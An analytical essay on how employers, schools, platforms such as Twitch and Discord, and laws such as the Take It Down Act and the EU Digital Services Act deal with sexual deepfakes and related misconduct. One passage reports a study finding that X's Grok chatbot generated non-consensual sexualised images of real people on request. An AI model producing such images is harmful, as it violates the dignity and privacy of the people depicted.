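At the Triple Play sports bar in Connecticut, employees complained on Facebook that the owners had made mistakes with their taxes. The bar fired two of them, one for adding an insulting comment and the other for "liking" the original complaint. In 2015, the Second Circuit upheld a finding that both had acted lawfully. In Okonowsky, colleagues' "likes" were part of the evidence of harassment. An employer therefore has to consider what an employee supported as well as whether the post was rude.

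The same court went further in *NLRB v. Pier Sixty* (2017). A catering worker had insulted his manager and the manager's mother in obscene terms on Facebook and urged colleagues to vote for a union. The judges ruled that his post was protected but placed the case at the outer edge of what the law allows. An AI parody of a manager as a miser, shared during a pay dispute, might well be protected, but a sexual deepfake of her almost certainly would not be, even if it included a slogan about wages.

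The First Amendment also protects public employees, but less than it protects students or other citizens. The main case is *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which an Illinois school board dismissed a teacher for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The US Supreme Court ruled for him. Courts first ask whether the employee spoke as a citizen on a matter of public concern. If so, they weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services efficiently.

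A public employee's First Amendment claim over sexual material about a colleague will usually fail at the first step, the requirement that the speech address a matter of legitimate public concern. In *City of San Diego v. Roe* (2004), a police officer sold videos of himself stripping off a police uniform and performing a sexual act. The Supreme Court allowed the city to dismiss him because the videos did not meet that requirement. An officer who uses a colleague's face without her consent has an even weaker claim than Roe, who used his own body.

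Political posts are much riskier to punish. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), the Supreme Court protected a clerical worker in a Texas constable's office who heard that someone had shot President Reagan and said she hoped the next attempt would succeed. Many public employers faced similar cases after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. Ball State University in Indiana dismissed Suzanne Swierc, a health educator, over a Facebook post about his death and later settled with her for $225,000, according to GBH's *People fired over Charlie Kirk posts get big payouts* (2026). Florida's wildlife agency dismissed a biologist who had reposted a meme about Kirk on her personal Instagram account, and she sued to get her job back, Legal Reader reports. A settlement sets no precedent, but the sum suggests how much it can cost a public employer to give in to public anger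 about a post.

### At-will employment and the British alternative

These limits give most private employees little protection. In every state except Montana, employment is normally at will, which means that an employer may dismiss someone for any reason that no law or contract forbids, or for no reason. The employer does not have to prove that the conduct happened at work or affected it. A company that learns that an employee has made a fake nude of a colleague can dismiss him the same day.

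An employer can also dismiss an employee over a false story. Private employees generally have no right to the notice and hearing that *Goss* gives public-school students. A union contract may require a good reason for dismissal, and public employees with job protection are entitled to hear the evidence and respond. Anyone else who loses a job over a recording of a cloned voice may have to sue the person who made it, if that person can be identified. An employer worried about a harassment claim therefore has much more reason to dismiss quickly than to check whether the employee did it.

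British employers have to be more careful. An employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal, and a tribunal will apply a test from *British Home Stores v. Burchell*, a 1978 case about suspected dishonesty over staff purchases. The employer must have genuinely believed that the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and investigated as much as was reasonable. Dismissal must also be a reasonable response to what the employer found. Under the official code of practice, employers should consider how a criminal charge or conviction outside work affects the person's suitability for the job and relations with colleagues and customers. Wardlaw similarly focused on effect, but in Britain this focus limits the employer's power to punish.

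A British employer that dismissed someone over a recording of a cloned voice, without asking where it came from or listening to the employee's denial, would probably lose an unfair dismissal claim. But the *Burchell* test does not require the employer to be right, so if it had investigated properly and an expert had wrongly called the recording genuine, the dismissal could be fair even though the employee never said the words.

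## Twitch's rule on conduct elsewhere and the duty to remove images

A platform that learns of a sexual deepfake can close the maker's account, delete the picture, or both. Schools and employers mostly have to act against the person, because they rarely control the server that holds the image. Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, has one of the most detailed rules for closing accounts over conduct off the platform. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act has required platforms to delete such pictures since May 2026.

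### Twitch's list of offences

Twitch announced in 2018 that it might act on harassment outside its own service. Marinett (2021), in *The new frontier of platform policy*, quotes the rule, a single sentence about hateful conduct or harassment directed at Twitch users. The rule's first real test came in summer 2020, when people across the gaming industry publicly described sexual harassment and assault. One streamer collected more than 400 of their stories. Twitch indefinitely suspended several prominent streamers without explaining its decisions.

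Twitch published a fuller policy in April 2021, *Our Plan for Addressing Severe Off-Service Misconduct* (2021). If a user harasses someone on Twitch, moderators can take related conduct on other sites into account. If everything happened elsewhere, Twitch acts only on serious offences that put its community at substantial risk, such as deadly violence, terrorism, sexual assault, the sexual exploitation of children and credible threats.

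Twitch's *Community Guidelines* now also list persistent spreading of harmful misinformation, doxxing (maliciously publishing private details such as a home address) and swatting (making a false emergency report to send police to someone's home). The rule applies even if the victim does not use Twitch and the offender was not a user at the time. Twitch reasons that people who do such things are more likely to break its rules or endanger others on the service. It therefore justifies acting on outside conduct by predicting how a member will behave, whereas a school usually needs evidence of harm to its own students or work.

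The list clearly covers someone who distributes a sexual deepfake of a child, but it is much less clear whether it covers someone who distributes one of an adult. The closest entry is "non-consensual sexual activities", which seems to mean physical acts. Twitch's separate rule on sexual harassment bans creating or sharing deepfake intimate images of an identifiable person. But under the guidelines, Twitch will investigate outside behaviour unconnected to an incident on Twitch only if it is one of the listed severe offences.

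Suppose a streamer makes a sexual deepfake of a 25-year-old rival and posts it on another site. If he taunts her about it in her Twitch chat, moderators can count the picture against him. If he never mentions it on Twitch, she has to persuade the company that it is one of the severe offences. She could succeed, because the list of those offences gives examples and may not be exhaustive, but she would have an easier case if he had maliciously published her address.

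### The 2023 rules on sexual deepfakes

Twitch rewrote its rules on sexual deepfakes after a streamer called Atrioc accidentally showed viewers an open tab on a site that hosted them, including some of female streamers, during a broadcast in January 2023. Tubefilter's *Twitch will permaban streamers who create, share, or promote deepfakes* (2023) quotes the changes Twitch announced that March. Anyone who intentionally promotes, creates or shares such an image can receive an indefinite suspension for a first offence. Twitch also removes the image and penalises the streamer even if it appears only briefly or the streamer shows it to condemn it. As worded, the rule could apply to a woman who shows a fake of herself to tell viewers what somebody has done to her.

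Twitch described the changes as a clarification, because its rules already prohibited deepfakes. It did not think deepfakes were a problem on its own service, but recognised that some streamers, almost all of them women, might face them "on the internet at large". It is therefore surprising that the off-service list still does not mention them.

### Evidence and appeals

Twitch has its own records of what users do on Twitch but depends on other people's evidence for anything else. In 2021 it hired a law firm experienced in workplace and campus investigations but declined to name the firm, according to Inverse's *Twitch answers 6 urgent questions about its off-service misconduct policy*. Twitch promised to act only on a preponderance of evidence, meaning that the accusation is more likely true than not.

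Under the guidelines, Twitch now accepts material that the accused user uploaded, or a report from the victim with suitable evidence. Screenshots from people who were not directly involved usually count only if other verifiable evidence supports them or an outside investigator authenticates them. This precaution is sensible when anyone can fake a screenshot or clone a voice, but it is hard on a victim whose only proof is a stranger's screenshot of a message that has since disappeared.

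Twitch's ordinary penalties run from a warning to an indefinite suspension, and Marinett found that indefinite suspension was common for conduct outside Twitch. In 2021 Twitch said it would not act against an account until it had finished investigating. This protects the income of streamers who are wrongly accused, but it also means that victims have to share the service with the people who harmed them until the investigation ends.

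A suspended user can appeal, and Twitch may restore the account if the offence happened long ago, the person has been through a trusted form of rehabilitation, such as a prison sentence, and investigators find no clear danger to the community. It allows no appeal for particularly egregious offences that present a physical safety risk. Refusing an appeal is easy to defend after a criminal conviction, but much harder when the only finding is Twitch's own, on a standard of proof that accepts a fair chance of error.

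Marinett describes a competitive gamer whom Twitch suspended in 2020 after he apologised for a sexual relationship with a minor. The next month he withdrew the apology and said he had been the victim. He later said he had appealed. Outsiders could not tell what evidence Twitch had relied on, or what it would need to reverse the suspension.

Twitch tells the people involved how a case ended, but not the public. It has a good reason, since even a short explanation could identify a victim. But an unexplained ban can also seem to confirm whatever rumour is going round. Marinett wants platforms to keep such rules. He suggests that Twitch publish more about its procedure and give the accused a clear chance to answer, neither of which requires naming anyone. Twitch told a reporter in 2021 that accused users would be able to respond, but it left this out of the written policy.

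### Discord's narrower rule

Discord, the chat platform where the Lancaster boys traded their images, introduced a rule on outside behaviour in 2022. *Addressing Harmful off Platform Behavior* (2022) covers violent groups, threats, acts of violence and the sexualisation of children. As evidence, Discord accepts police action, legal requests, reputable press coverage and public posts that it can confidently link to a user. The current version, the *Off-Platform Behaviors Policy Explainer*, requires that the conduct involve physical harm or a risk of it. Discord must also have "high confidence" that the conduct happened and that it has identified the right account. This sounds stricter than Twitch's standard, though Discord does not define "high confidence". Discord may decline to act on conduct more than five years old.

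A fake nude of an adult made and shared elsewhere would usually fall outside this rule, unless it came with a threat. Discord has much wider powers over images on its own service. Its *Non-Consensual Intimate Media Policy Explainer* bans AI-made sexual images of adults who have not consented and warns that the company may act against accounts that are merely present in a server sharing them. By contrast, the public school in Albany could not punish students who had only followed the abusive account.

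Neither Discord nor Twitch publishes figures showing how often it bans people for conduct elsewhere. Discord's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 107,941 accounts permanently disabled for adult sexual content between March 2025 and March 2026, and 16,288 for harassment and bullying. It has no separate row for off-platform behaviour, and the sexual content figure covers far more than deepfakes. Twitch's *Report March 2026* (2026), which deals with disinformation, lists one indefinite suspension in 2025 under the rule on persistent misinformation, for which Twitch weighs behaviour on and off the service. Twitch appears to have published no total for its other off-service offences. We can't tell whether these rules deter anyone without knowing how often the companies use them.

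A ban also comes too late to prevent the harm to the person pictured. Marinett points out that deleting harmful content reduces the harm directly, whereas a ban for conduct elsewhere can only discourage others, express disapproval or keep the offender away. A streamer who loses his Twitch account over a sexual deepfake posted on another site has lost a great deal, but the ban does not remove the deepfake from that site.

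### How the Take It Down Act works

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. It is separate from the free Take It Down service for under-18s.

The first part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act created a federal crime that took effect at once. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, describe the offence as "knowingly publishing" real or synthetic intimate images without consent. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern. For a fake of a child, they must show that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The fake has to look real to a reasonable person, so a crude collage would not count. Making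 an image and keeping it private is not an offence under this Act.

The second part deals with removal. It applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains. Email is exempt. To make a valid request, the person shown, or someone acting for them, must send the platform:

- a signature, which can be electronic;
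- enough information to find the image;
- a short statement that they believe in good faith that it was published without their consent;
- contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down. It must also remove known identical copies, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

The request does not concern who made the picture, where they were or which tool they used. The girl in the Saturday case would not have to identify the boy or prove that the image affected her school. She would not need to know whether AI was involved, because the duty also covers genuine pictures. This avoids nearly all the arguments about nexus that schools have had to fight in court.

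She still has to find the image. If it is in a private chat, she may need one of the four friends to tell her where it is. Removing it from the service will not delete copies the friends saved on their phones. An altered copy may not count as "identical", so a student who crops the picture and reposts it could force her to make another request.

In a letter to US senators, Twitch (2024) explained why it does not use hash matching, which relies on the same kind of digital fingerprint as the Take It Down service. Broadcasting a picture on a live stream changes its pixels, so the fingerprints no longer match. Twitch instead relies on software that scans streams for nudity and on users' reports, 95 percent of which it reviewed within an hour in the second half of 2023. Even an hour may be too long on a live service, because the audience has already seen the picture.

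### Enforcement so far

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It set up a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or offer no way to make them (FTC, 2026). In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC states that each violation can cost a platform $53,088 and suggests giving every request a tracking number and keeping victims informed.

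The FTC sent reminders to large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, the week before the deadline of 19 May 2026. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that, the day after the duty came into force, the FTC wrote to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, warning them that they appeared to have no process for removal requests. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law, reports the first seizures of internet domains under it. No fine for breaking the 48-hour rule appears to have been announced yet.

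Those 12 letters are an odd use of a removal law, because a nudification site could comply by adding a request form and answering every request within 48 hours, while continuing to make new fakes. The letters will do the most good if the operators would rather close than give the FTC an address.

### False requests and the missing counter-notice

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, and other critics say the removal duty is easy to abuse. They compare it with US copyright law, under which a platform also takes material down after a complaint. Under copyright law, the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice, and the platform normally restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. A complainant who knowingly lies can owe damages.

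The Take It Down Act contains neither safeguard. It also protects a platform from liability for removing a picture in good faith, even if the picture is lawful. A platform therefore risks $53,088 if it hesitates over a doubtful request, but almost nothing if it deletes the picture. A politician could use a false request to remove an embarrassing news photograph, or a former partner could use one to remove an adult performer's legal work.

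Supporters can reply that copyright is a poor model, because a girl whose classmates are looking at a fake nude of her can't wait two weeks for a dispute to be resolved the way a film studio can. A counter-notice that put the image back would also let the poster prolong the abuse, and might force her to sue under her own name. Deleting a lawful nude by mistake also usually does less damage than leaving up an unlawful one.

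The reply justifies fast removal but not the lack of any remedy afterwards. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline, let posters contest a removal while the picture stays down, and penalise people who knowingly make false requests. None of this would delay removal for a genuine victim. Nobody can say how common abuse of the process is until platforms publish how many requests they receive and reject. Discord has opened a reporting route under the Act and plans to release data in future reports.

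### What happened to images reported on X

The best evidence that a legal duty changes platforms' behaviour comes from before the Act. In 2024, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images on X, then reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright breaches. X removed every image reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others within three weeks. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) also summarises this result.

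A split of 25 to nothing is far too large to be chance. To avoid harming anyone, the test used images of invented people, so X might have treated a real victim's complaint differently. The test also can't separate the law's effect from that of better forms or a larger copyright team. But the law probably explains any such advantage, since a platform that ignores valid copyright notices can become liable for its users' infringement. In 2024, X faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring a complaint from a woman shown in a fake nude.

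Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims. A girl who took the original selfie owns the rights to it and may have a claim over the altered version, but the photographer or the school usually owns the rights to a yearbook portrait. The Take It Down Act gives her a claim because the picture appears to show her body. Repeating the test on X now would show whether the new penalty has closed the gap. It would be more informative than the FTC's count of complaints, because the researchers would know exactly what they had reported and when.

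Other evidence from 2026 is discouraging. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews in which victims described platforms' reporting systems as opaque, hostile and ineffective. They also cite Cuevas and Ribeiro's study of three forums where people make sexual fakes, which found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity. This finding is limited evidence against removal duties, because a removal duty begins with a request from the person shown, who often doesn't know that the forum exists.

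Fontana and colleagues studied Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. Users can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and the result appears publicly in the same thread. The researchers collected about two million conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. About 3 percent of these, or 1,500, contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent. Private individuals made up 22.7 percent of the targets.

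Grok is an outside tool for a school but part of X's own service, so X could stop many of these images before anyone had to report them. The removal duty may not cover all of them, because the study counted pictures that put a person in a revealing outfit, while the Act covers only nudity and sexual acts. If Grok put a woman in a bikini, she would have to rely on X's own rules. The study's data end almost two months before the 48-hour duty began, so they can't show how well X has complied.

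### Platforms' speech rights and users' appeals

A user whom Twitch bans has no First Amendment claim against it, but Twitch may have one against a state that restricts its moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting content moderation, the US Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in protected expression when it decides which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on the laws.

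A state that tried to make Twitch keep a user would probably face this argument, though it is weaker for bans for off-service conduct than for feeds. A platform that removes a post is choosing what to publish, but one that bans a man for an assault at a party may have no objection to anything he has posted. A court could see such a ban as closer to a shop refusing a customer. Twitch would answer that its choice of broadcasters also shapes what it offers viewers.

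European users have more protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a platform that removes a post or closes an account must give the user specific reasons. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a free internal appeal for at least six months, and they may not let software alone decide it. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, although its decision does not bind the platform. Platforms must also stop processing complaints, for a time, from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. The US law has no equivalent provision for false requests.

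These rights may not cover bans for conduct outside Twitch, where users need them most. The duty to give reasons applies when a platform acts because "information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks its terms. A fake nude uploaded to Twitch is plainly such information, but an assault, or an image the user posted only on another site, is not obviously so. A court might read the phrase broadly, since losing an account harms the user just as much either way. But Twitch could argue that it must fully explain deleting a European streamer's clip but need not explain banning him for something he did elsewhere. While the law was still a proposal, Marinett urged regulators to consider the difference between conduct on and off a platform.

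### Acting against the tool

Governments can also try to stop the images from being made. An EU ban on AI nudification apps, which also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Legislators added it to the EU's AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect.

American officials have relied more on lawsuits. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had drawn about 200 million visits in six months. By the following summer his office reported that ten had gone offline or were no longer available in California. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind an app that a classmate had allegedly used to make a fake nude of her. The company was registered in the British Virgin Islands, and she may struggle to collect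 any money even if she wins.

A successful action of this kind protects people whom a user has not yet thought of targeting, and nobody has to search a student's phone or decide what counts as off campus. But users can switch tools. When Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, many of the forum's more than 90,000 subscribers moved to a dedicated site, according to Ding and colleagues. Some of the programs also run on home computers, where no regulator can switch them off.

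Ding and colleagues therefore look beyond the apps to the businesses that support them, including app stores, search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. US attorneys general have already written to search engines and payment companies. Pressure on these companies could work even when the operator is abroad, because a site that can't take card payments or appear in search results loses most of its casual customers. Those customers probably include a fifteen-year-old acting on impulse, but not a determined adult who already has the software.
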